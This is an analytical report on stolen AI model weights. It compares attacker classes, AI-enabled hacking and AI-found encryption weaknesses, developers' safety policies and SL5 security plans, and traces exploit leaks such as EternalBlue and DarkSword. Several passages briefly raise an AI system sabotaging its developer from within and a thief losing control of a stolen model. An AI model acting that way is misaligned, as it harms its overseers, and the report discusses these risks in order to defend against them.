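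That goes too far for the most advanced operations, since a lone hacktivist with Claude still can't intercept a country's communications or place an agent inside a supplier. But for ordinary break-ins, it undermines the idea that removing the labour limit mainly helps states. Turning one person into the equivalent of a team may be a bigger change than enlarging an intelligence service that already has 100 hackers. The states' term in the estimate grows, but it may not become a larger share of the total.

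*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the most detailed figures available. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account got a risk score out of 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

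Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. The tasks users gave the model mattered more. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network, and they averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The 2025 Chinese campaign used no wider a range of techniques than many medium-risk users, but it scored the maximum of 100 because the attackers had linked the steps into one largely automatic attack.

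The rise from 33 to 56 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it, and they included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The score measures how worrying a case is, so a high score doesn't mean an attack succeeded. The published figures are also split by period, not by class of attacker, so they can't show whether states or criminals drove the increase.

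The sample also cannot show how much the best intelligence services gain. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. If the most skilled hackers stay away, a study of banned accounts will find a weak link between skill and risk partly because it includes so few of them.

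Criminals can attack more often without a stolen frontier model. Anthropic describes a market in which brokers sell stolen access keys to attackers and unauthorised resellers. The buyers can then run Claude at the key owner's expense, and their activity appears under the owner's name.

This access raises the baseline for the estimate. Stealing ordinary Claude weights would now add little to what these criminals can do, though stealing a restricted model would add more.

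### Weaknesses in encryption

States and criminals differ more in codebreaking than in hacking. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. RSA, a widely used method, depends on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number. Anyone who found a fast way to do this could read messages that RSA protects.

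On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. These newer methods use different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The NSA and two other agencies also said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

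Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They also moved up their plans to replace their own encryption to the first half of 2027.

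Outsiders know little about how serious the weaknesses are. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing. He advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common cryptographic methods. But *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

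VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, and one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal it. Their joint statement did not announce a pause.

If a working attack needs enormous computing power, a state could run it but few criminals could. The state may also have stored years of intercepted traffic. Diplomatic messages and informants' names can stay valuable for decades, while a stolen card number is worthless once the bank replaces the card.

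A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca makes the difference precise. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the number of years until its owner changes to safer encryption, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old kind. Some secrets will come out too early if:

x + y > z

Suppose a ministry must keep its messages secret for 25 years, will change its encryption in four years, and faces an attacker who needs ten years to break its current encryption. Because 25 + 4 is more than 10, the attacker will be able to read copied messages that still need to be secret. Card details that must stay secret for three years are safe, because 3 + 4 is less than 10. If the attacker stole findings that cut the ten years to five, some card details would become vulnerable too, and the attacker could read the ministry's messages five years sooner. Changing the encryption protects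 only later messages, because the ministry can't recall copies that a foreign service has already made.

A thief might need only the findings, not the model. A limit on outgoing data can make a theft of the weights take months, but a written account of a mathematical weakness might take up one megabyte, which would pass through a one-megabit-a-second connection in about eight seconds. An employee could also remember the main idea. The findings may therefore be more exposed than the weights, and the companies had already held them for months when the December security reviews placed the companies at or just below SL3.

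A state's gain from the theft depends on how soon it could make the same discovery itself. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding similar things. Their own experience supports her argument, since two companies found weaknesses separately within a short time. If a Chinese laboratory would make the discovery a year later, the theft gives China one extra year of reading other people's messages. That is less than permanent access, but still far more than most criminals could use.

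Cryptocurrency is the obvious exception. Common cryptocurrencies rely on elliptic-curve signatures, so a thief who could forge the owner's signature could take the money at once. Some wallets hold enough to pay for a great deal of computing. The most likely attacker would have a state's resources and want to steal money.

### Attackers who fit no class

North Korea has hackers of that kind. The FBI blamed them for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. They work for a government, but much of their work is theft. If an assessor classes them as criminals because they steal money, their exposure falls from 0.8, the figure used in the earlier examples, to 0.02. Suppose they attempt 50 large thefts a year and a stolen model adds 0.1 to their chance of success in each (both figures are invented). The estimate then falls from four extra successful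 thefts a year to 0.1.

If the assessor groups the North Koreans with other states, the exposure estimate is about right but the harm estimate is wrong, because most state hackers are after secrets. Grouping them with criminals and adjusting the averages for the whole class doesn't work either, because the averages don't reflect that the most active group is also the one most likely to have the model. Suppose the class contains the North Koreans and 199 ordinary groups that each make one attempt a year at an exposure of 0.02. Calculating each group separately gives about 4.4 extra successes a year, while multiplying the class's average exposure by its average attempt rate gives about 0.6.

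North Korea also weakens the case for treating some defences as unnecessary at SL3. RAND's scores suggest that crime syndicates almost never get an agent hired by the target. American prosecutors have described one scheme that placed North Korean IT workers in remote jobs at more than 300 companies under false identities. The workers mostly wanted wages, but one hired by an AI company could later receive other orders.

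An assessor can also go wrong by grouping criminals whom a state tolerates or employs with other small groups. In 2019 the US Treasury said that the leader of Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime group, also worked for Russia's security service. If Russia had a stolen model, a gang like that would have a much better chance of getting it than a gang in a country that arrests its hackers. The earlier example put the chance of onward spread at 0.1, which gave small groups an exposure of about 0.1. For a favoured gang with a one in two chance of receiving the model, the same formula gives 1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.41. Applying that figure to all 200 small groups would badly overstate the danger, so favoured gangs need a separate line in the assessment.

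The Hunan students are even harder to classify. Anthropic calls their work espionage, and their automated system collected material that matched the Chinese state's intelligence priorities. One of the students was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. But the only victims they broke into by hand were in China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. They may have been contractors, or students building a portfolio. Based on resources alone, an assessor would rank them near a small criminal gang, but if an agency was directing them, they might have had access to whatever that agency had stolen.

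The attackers' hacking ability is almost no guide to the danger in the Yemen case. The Next Web reports that a cell in the north of the country used Claude Code in place of software engineers on three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. The Iran-backed Houthi movement controls most of the north, so the cell may have had the launch sites and workshops of something close to a government.

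Classing this cell as an ordinary small group would understate what it could do with a model, since most small groups have no missiles to guide, while classing it as a state would overstate its chance of stealing the model. Anthropic notes that the expertise to write guidance software used to be scarce and expensive, while materials and manufacturing remain a constraint. A group that already has rockets but lacks programmers therefore gains an unusual amount from a model, and it could get this help through an ordinary Claude account. The model's exposure rating for this cell should reflect how well Anthropic screens its customers and whether a sponsor such as Iran would share a stolen copy, since the cell's own ability to break into a data centre hardly matters.

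## Automated AI research: which attackers safety policies say must be kept out

A state could also use a stolen model to build better AI. If the model could do the work of AI researchers, the state could have thousands of copies develop a successor, then use the successor to design weapons, break into networks or overtake its rivals economically. An assessor can't measure this harm by counting attacks, because it comes from a shift in the balance of power and from whatever the state does with its new advantage.

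In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for American policy on highly capable AI, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year.

### Why computing power matters so much

A thief would gain both the model's existing capabilities and faster research. Suppose a state's AI programme is a year behind the leading American company. Copying the company's model closes the gap at once. If the model also doubles the speed of the state's research, the state makes two years' progress in the following year. It ends that year two years ahead of where it would have been without the theft, with one year coming from the copy and one from the faster research.

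Anyone with the weights gets the first gain, but the second requires a great deal of computing power, because the copies need chips both to run and to test their ideas. If the state had only enough chips for a tenth of the speed-up, the second gain would shrink from a year to about five weeks.

RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model costs up to half a cent per thousand tokens, which gives a rough idea of who could afford automated AI research. At that rate, a copy producing 100 tokens a second (a speed assumed for illustration) would cost up to about $16,000 a year. Ten thousand copies would cost up to about $160 million a year, not counting the cost of experiments. A gang with $1 million could run about 60 copies for a year, but it couldn't pay for even one training run like GPT-4's, which reportedly cost $78 million.

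In the earlier weapons example, an expected four states and four small groups held the stolen model. If a small group could do only a thousandth as much AI research with it as a state could (also an invented figure), states would account for 99.9 per cent of the added harm, compared with about 5 per cent of the added attacks in the weapons example. Even if onward spread raised the small groups' exposure to 0.098, the total added harm would rise by less than half a per cent. States would also have few of the reasons for restraint that they have with biological weapons, so nearly every state with a copy and enough chips would probably use it. Security that keeps out only criminals therefore removes almost none of this risk.

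Not every state that can steal a model has the chips to exploit it, so the number of dangerous states may be one or two instead of the five in the example. Large AI companies have both the chips and the engineers, so for this kind of harm a rival company belongs closer to a top state than to a crime syndicate. The estimate leaves out the separate danger that the thief might lose control of the stolen model or its successors.

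### Anthropic's list of attackers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that matches dangerous capabilities to the attackers a developer should be able to stop. The table has separate columns for what Anthropic recommends to the whole industry and what it plans to do itself.

| Capability | Attackers to stop | Security recommended to the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
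|---|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | ASL-3 or better |
| Replacing scarce experts in designing novel weapons | Well-resourced, well-staffed teams | Roughly SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers | ASL-3 or better, covering more kinds of misuse |
| Ability to sabotage important work without human direction | The AI system itself | Monitoring, code review and limits on access | Regular public reports on the risk |
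| Automating research in fields such as AI, energy or weapons | Any team, including those backed by top-tier states, and insiders with full access | Roughly SL4, plus strong internal controls | Ambitious security research and close monitoring of internal AI development |

The first two rows match the two threats described in the chapter on biological weapons. Anthropic imagines the team behind a novel weapon as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The last row covers everyone, including the company's chief executive. Internal controls should prevent even the chief executive from getting around the company's rules on how staff use the models.

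For now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to keep accelerating. Doubling is demanding. If developers normally achieved a ninefold gain in a year, they would need to achieve an 81-fold gain, or two years' progress, in the same time.

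In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model doesn't cross the threshold merely by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. This rule makes sense for spotting runaway improvement, but it's a poor measure of what a thief would gain. If research would run at half speed without the model, a state that lacks such a model could double its research speed by stealing it, even though the developer's progress looks normal. A model could therefore be well worth stealing before it triggers the strictest recommendations.

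The last row is also inconsistent. Anthropic wants top-tier states kept out but says this "would likely mean" security roughly in line with SL4. RAND did not design SL4 to stop a state's top-priority operations, and a state would probably give top priority to a model that could automate AI research. SL4 would therefore be too weak against the attackers Anthropic names.

Anthropic saw less need to prevent theft in May 2025, when it excluded more insiders from the attackers ASL-3 must protect against. It argued that the dangers of a model able to automate entry-level AI research came from the AI sabotaging the company from within, and generally didn't depend on stolen weights. That was a reasonable priority for a model that could replace only junior staff, but it is much less convincing for one that could replace the whole research department.

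### What Anthropic recommends and what it commits to

Anthropic plans more security than it recommends for known weapons, where the attackers are weakest, and less than it recommends where they are strongest. For novel weapons, it plans ASL-3 but recommends SL4. For automated research, it promises "moonshot" projects to find better defences against the best-resourced attackers, but does not commit to a security level by any date.

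An earlier version of the policy went a little further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as expecting dramatic acceleration to require protection against theft by states. It also criticises Anthropic for setting no numerical threshold for its security, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the measures were sufficient. The 2026 policy has the same weakness, since a developer need only make a "strong argument" that attackers won't become significantly more dangerous.

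Anthropic explains the gap as a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused to build stronger defences and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is strong for theft by states, because a state can choose the easiest target. Suppose, for illustration, that three companies have equally capable models and a state has a 0.8 chance of stealing each one. Its chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. If one company cuts its chance of theft to 0.1, the state's chance falls only to 1 − 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.964. If all three do so, it falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27.

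The excuse that a thief could get an equivalent model elsewhere doesn't hold when one company is well ahead. Anthropic accepts this and promises that if it had a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development until it could show that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. It also promises to match its competitors' overall protection if all of them can make strong safety arguments. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some have weak security.

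### Would a safety regime make theft harmless?

Anthropic would let developers bound by a "credible industry-wide safety regime" stop treating each other as threats to their weights. Their security should still be strong enough to stop the most capable attackers outside the regime. If the United States and China both joined, for example, a developer might plan mainly for attacks by North Korea. This could explain why Anthropic asks for only SL4, but no such regime exists, so the clause does not yet apply to anyone.

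The idea behind the clause is sensible, because a thief who must follow the same safety rules as the developer is less likely to cause a catastrophe with the stolen copy. However, the regime would reduce the chance of misuse only if its members complied, and it would not reduce the state's ability to steal. If there were a 90 per cent chance that a state kept to the rules, a tenth of the original risk would remain. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons treaty, and a copied model is far easier to hide than a weapons factory.

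A member could also leave the regime. Countries can withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* comes from a task force that wants laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, which would itself take years of preparation. Under a similar withdrawal rule, a state could leave and steal a model before the developer had raised its defences. Even if every member stayed, each extra copy of the model would give outsiders another target, as in the earlier example where five states each stole it.

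The biggest problem is that even safe use of a stolen model can shift the balance of power. Anthropic lists rapid disruption of that balance among its reasons for worrying about automated research. A state could follow every safety rule while using the model to overtake its rivals in weapons or industry. The clause would therefore suit rival companies that share a regulator and can sue each other over a theft much better than it would suit rival governments.

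### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, using levels broadly based on RAND's. In February 2025 it recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. It recommended SL3 for a model that substantially sped up AI progress and SL4 for one that could automate the work of its AI research teams at a similar cost.

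The company reasoned that anyone with such a model and enough computing power could quickly reach capabilities far beyond the others on its list. This need for chips is also why top states are the main concern. For biological weapons, as the first chapter described, the company reasoned that the people who would gain most from a model were unlikely to be able to steal it. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, objects that SL2 stops neither crime syndicates nor insiders. The objection is fair even if a syndicate has no interest in biology, because it could sell what it stole to people who would gain more from it.

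Google DeepMind lists version 3.1, from April 2026, as the latest version of its Frontier Safety Framework. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the company raised the security standard for misuse to a new "Level 2+", which adds insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing. Rijo (2026) reported the change in September in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. The three types are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The change partly answers Nevo's objection.

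Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still links the critical levels of AI research ability to recommended security levels, but it allows exceptions. Google can accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The three-company calculation supports the first exception, because a state would steal from another company instead. But if every company relied on that exception, none would have to improve. Google admits that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

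Google also argues that its own progress is good evidence of what a model can do, because no outsider is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. That is probably true of companies and criminals. The most likely exception is a government that made AI research a national priority, which is also the most important attacker to keep from stealing the model.

### Describing attackers by what they have

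Many of the policies that Zhang surveyed in April 2026 describe attackers vaguely. The start-up Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing to break into critical infrastructure. Major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published nothing about attackers, although they can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

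Zhang's alternative is to rate an attacker separately on the six attributes mentioned in the first chapter.

| Attribute | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Uses AI through ordinary interfaces | Makes breakthroughs in AI |
| Prior knowledge | Knows nothing about the relevant field | Has complete mastery of it |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster | 100 or more people in a lasting institution |
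| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities that it controls |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more |
| Time | Less than a day | Six months or more |

Five attributes have five ratings each and infrastructure has four, which gives 12,500 possible profiles. An assessor would use only a handful, but profiles can describe attackers that simple labels miss. For instance, the rocket-building cell in Yemen would rate higher on infrastructure than on technical skill. Zhang's own example is a small extremist cell with little money but plenty of knowledge and patience.

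The ratings can also make tests more realistic. Testers might give the model five tries at a task if the assumed attacker has little time and money, and a hundred if the attacker is patient and well funded. Without an agreed description of the attacker, two companies can appear to measure the same risk while assuming quite different attackers.

The scheme works less well for automated AI research, which Zhang's survey didn't cover. The money scale stops at $10 million and the organisation scale at 100 people, so a medium-sized company and a superpower could both get the top score on every scale. Computing power largely determines how much a thief could do with the model, but it has no scale of its own, so an assessor would need to add one.

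The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign its safety and security chapter to set a security goal that specifies which attackers their defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published an example safety framework based mainly on this chapter.

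The Code doesn't require SL4 or SL5, and signing it is voluntary. But a list of named attackers lets outsiders see which ones have been left out, which wasn't possible with several of the policies in Zhang's survey. A company that publicly warns about theft by states would also find it awkward to argue that it doesn't expect such theft.

### Deterring states or stopping them

Governments and companies disagree about how to handle the strongest attackers, even once those attackers are named. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think making AI companies secure against superpowers is implausible. They would protect the weights against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, and rely on deterrence to restrain rival states.

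*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project, first through hidden sabotage or cyberattacks and, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. The paper also proposes tracking advanced chips, much as governments track enriched uranium, to keep terrorists from using powerful AI.

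Hendrycks and colleagues give two main reasons for not trying to stop theft by states. The first is that trying would harm American research. They say a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send their talent abroad. The second is that public release may be far worse than theft by a superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to use biological weapons. The second reason fits the weapons example, where small groups caused most of the added attacks, but not automated research, where states cause nearly all the harm.

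Theft also fits poorly with their plan. They list stealing weights among a series of escalating hostile acts, alongside covert sabotage of training. Sabotage slows a dangerous project, but theft leaves it running and lets the thief start another. A state that feared its rival's model might prefer stealing it to destroying it, and there would then be two such projects instead of none.

Deterring the thief would also be difficult, because the United States would first have to know that a rival was using a stolen model for research. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't see whose model is running inside. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site follows the rules. These might work eventually, but they would require the cooperation of a state that was hiding a theft.

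*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the plan on other grounds, arguing that threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation and that deterrence would probably slow AI progress only temporarily. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept part of this, since they describe the standoff as temporary and want states to use the time to agree on ways of checking each other's projects.

The two strategies also conflict in practice. An intruder who can secretly damage a model during training can often copy it too, so defences against theft also protect against sabotage. Advocates of SL5 see this as a benefit, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it raises the danger, because a rival that could no longer interfere quietly might turn to missiles. In the estimate, deterrence lowers the chance that a state would use a stolen model to seek dominance, while SL5 lowers the model's exposure to that state.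 Nobody has tested either strategy against a state that badly wanted such a model.

### What SL5 would cost and when it could be ready

Nevo, who led RAND's study of securing model weights, wants the United States to have SL5 as an option. The government would pay for research and small pilot data centres now and decide later whether to use the full system. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories.

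Nevo argues that companies won't do this alone, because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind competitors that spent less. Anthropic describes the same collective action problem, but Nevo proposes public funding so that no single company has to pay for everyone's protection. His plan also avoids some of the objections from Hendrycks and colleagues, because it prepares an option for later use. A government could prepare the buildings and hardware without immediately removing foreign researchers or preventing its rivals from observing American projects.

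The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, is working on the technical side. One of its leaders said in a May 2025 talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), that about 40 people were trying to make SL5 possible for American laboratories within three years. By March 2026 the task force's technical group had grown to 100 people, and the target was 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on work that must begin years in advance, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to change their designs.

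Under the draft, the weights would stay in enclaves on SL5's isolated network. Each enclave would be within a single building and have physical limits on outgoing data. Staff would need one of five levels of clearance, and the people with the most sensitive access would work in pairs.

These rules would make some current training methods very difficult. Companies sometimes train one model across several sites, which requires enormous transfers of data. Under the draft, any transfer above the limit would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. The task force suggests that sites might have to synchronise some training once a day by physically delivering these devices, and admits that training across sites may be infeasible. It also doesn't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

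The burden of SL5 may be lighter for a company that automates its research. Today, AI companies earn money by serving models to customers over the internet, which is hard to do from an isolated network. The task force expects more of a model's value to come from research inside the laboratory, where isolation is less of a problem. It therefore treats a laboratory close to full automation as the main user of SL5.

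Such a laboratory might exist before SL5 does. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. If those forecasts are right and the task force meets its target, the defences would be ready at about the same time as the models or up to two years later. If they were later, a state might be able to steal the model before the buildings were finished, without having to defeat SL5.

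Even if a developer defended its model's weights perfectly, a state with enough chips could steal the training methods and build a similar model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways of stealing such methods and propose five levels of protection, matched to RAND's five tiers of attacker. As with the codebreaking discoveries, a limit on outgoing data would do little to protect the methods.

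The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know a complete method. At the highest levels, this could mean isolated offices and limits on travel, remote work and conversations between colleagues. *AI Security Priorities* reports that states already try to recruit insiders at American AI companies and to place people in remote jobs under false pretences. A recruited employee might never need access to the weights, because the most valuable information he could pass on might be something he learned in a meeting.

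## The EternalBlue leak: from a state service to criminals

The weapons example assumed a one in ten chance that a model stolen by a state would later reach smaller groups. Nobody can check that figure against a real stolen model, because no such theft is publicly known. But intelligence services have long kept exploits, which are also secret, valuable and easy to copy, and some have leaked. A service that loses an exploit is in much the same position as a state that loses its stolen copy of a model.

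The best-documented escape is that of EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the NSA built for its own use.

### From the NSA to two global worms

In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction hacking tools that it said came from the NSA. The security company mnemonic (2017) reports that the group couldn't get the price it wanted. The NSA learned of the theft and warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download, as part of their fifth leak. In *EternalBlue*, Kulkarni, Patil and colleagues (2018) call this leak the most damaging.

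Within a month, attackers were using the tools on a large scale. Check Point Research's *BROKERS IN THE SHADOWS* (2017) reports that one of the tools had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before the first famous attack. That attack began on 12 May, when a worm called WannaCry started encrypting files and demanding ransoms. It reached at least 150 countries, according to Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017), and English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. On 27 June a second worm, NotPetya, used the same exploit to destroy data in Ukraine and then at companies around the world. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

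Criminals used EternalBlue, for example to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but states launched the two worst attacks. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) ties WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia. The spread calculation in the weapons example counted only the small groups that a leak would reach, so for cyberattacks it leaves out attacks by states, which may be more damaging.

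The leak probably didn't help Russia and North Korea equally, and North Korea may have gained more. Russia's best hackers could very likely have written a similar exploit themselves, and NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords, so some of the $10 billion in damage would have happened without the leak.

Microsoft's fix limited the damage by protecting everyone who had installed it. A British researcher also largely stopped WannaCry within hours by registering an internet address that the worm checked before it spread. The fix existed only because the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw it had kept secret once it knew of the theft. A state that lost a stolen model would have no manufacturer to warn, and any warning would reveal that it had stolen the model.

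Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools, but many analysts suspected Russian intelligence. If they were right, a state can publish what it stole under an invented name. This weakens Banerjee's argument that a state wouldn't publish a model's weights because doing so would admit the theft. However, a hostile state would have less to gain from publishing a model than from publishing an exploit. Once an exploit is public, the software maker can fix the flaw, which ruins the exploit for its original owner. Publishing a model would hurt the developer's business, but the developer's own copy would work as well as before.

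The NSA may also have lost control of the exploit before the Shadow Brokers appeared. A Chinese hacking group was reportedly using it, or something very similar, from March 2016. The security company Symantec suggested in 2019 that the group might have rebuilt American tools from network traffic it recorded during an American attack.

### The executive who sold exploits to Russia

Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a company that develops exploits for the American government and selected allies. He had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). Over three years he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. An American court sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General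 Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

Williams sold the components for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, while his employer lost $35 million. An insider doesn't pay to develop what he steals, so he can sell it for a small fraction of its value. If the same were true of a model, the hundreds of millions of dollars a developer spends on training would be a poor guide to its black-market price. Even $4 million is more than the $1 million budget RAND assumes for a crime syndicate, but several gangs could split the price or wait for a cheaper resale.

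Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026) identifies the broker as Operation Zero and reports that, according to the US Treasury, it resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The Treasury also sanctioned an associate of the firm who is suspected of belonging to the ransomware group Trickbot. That doesn't prove that Trickbot got the tools, but it suggests that a broker who sells to the Russian government also has a close link to organised crime.

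The arrest ended Williams's sales but did not recover anything he had sold. His contracts with the broker also included regular payments for follow-on support, because exploits need maintenance as the software they attack changes. A buyer of stolen weights would depend much less on the seller, who could disappear after one payment.

### Two iPhone kits that changed hands

Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits for older iPhones, moved between three kinds of attacker within a year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it from a customer of a commercial surveillance company in February 2025 to suspected Russian spies that summer. They placed it on Ukrainian websites and used it only against selected visitors. By the end of the year, criminals in China were using the complete kit on fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency from anyone with a vulnerable phone. The CyberWire reports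 at least 42,000 compromised devices in total.

Google's researchers say it is unclear how the kit changed hands, but they suspect a market in second-hand exploits. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) concludes that the kit was very likely American, and that someone leaked or stole it before its resale. Its evidence includes notes in the code written in native-level English. iVerify's co-founder called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". Nextgov's article on Coruna mentions Williams but shows no link between Williams and the kit.

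Apple released the update that blocks Coruna in January 2024, and all the attacks Google observed came after that. The kit may have become easier to get because it was no longer much use against careful targets. A state might likewise guard a stolen model closely while it was the best available, and less closely once the state had a better one.

A newer kit, DarkSword, spread to several users at once. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) found that surveillance vendors and suspected state hackers had used it from November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. These users included the suspected Russian spies who had used Coruna. In March 2026 a version became publicly available. CyberScoop quotes Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future, who worried that the leak would "democratize" iPhone exploits, which had mostly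 been too expensive for anyone but states.

His concern was justified. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes a criminal operation that used both kits between May and November, through more than 480 advertising domains aimed at people in over 47 countries. Opening the page behind one of its advertisements was enough to infect a vulnerable phone. The criminals may not have got the kits from the public leak, but after it they no longer needed a private source. The leak also helped defenders, who could study the code, as Tom's Guide points out in *'Darksword' exploit just went global*.

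Spies kept using DarkSword after criminals had it. *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports on a campaign, discovered in October, by hackers linked to APT29 (also called Midnight Blizzard). A skilled service can save its secret tools by using one that many others have, which also makes it harder for investigators to tell who is responsible. Similarly, once several groups had copies of a stolen model, a state could share its own copy with less fear that anyone would trace the leak back to it.

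### Routes out of a state's hands

These cases give an assessor several separate routes to consider when estimating the chance of onward spread.

| Route | Case | What slowed or stopped it | Would it work for stolen weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from the service, then publication | EternalBlue | A fix for the flaw | Yes, and no fix would follow |
| Sale by an insider or contractor | Williams | Arrest, after three years | Yes, if he could copy the files |
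| Resale by a broker | Operation Zero, perhaps Coruna | Price, sanctions and software updates | Yes, though updates wouldn't help |
| Supply to several customers | DarkSword | Software updates | Yes, but a state has less reason to sell than a company |
| Copying a tool from an attack | Suspected Chinese copying of American tools | Nothing publicly known | No, because victims never receive the weights |
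| Gift to a proxy | No clear case among these exploits | Fear of misuse or discovery | Yes, as files or as access to a service |

Publication would help terrorists more than any other route, and it corresponds to the sixth route on Anthropic's list, theft followed by wide release. A private sale or gift would reach fewer people, but the public might never hear of it, so the known cases probably overstate the share of leaks that happen through publication.

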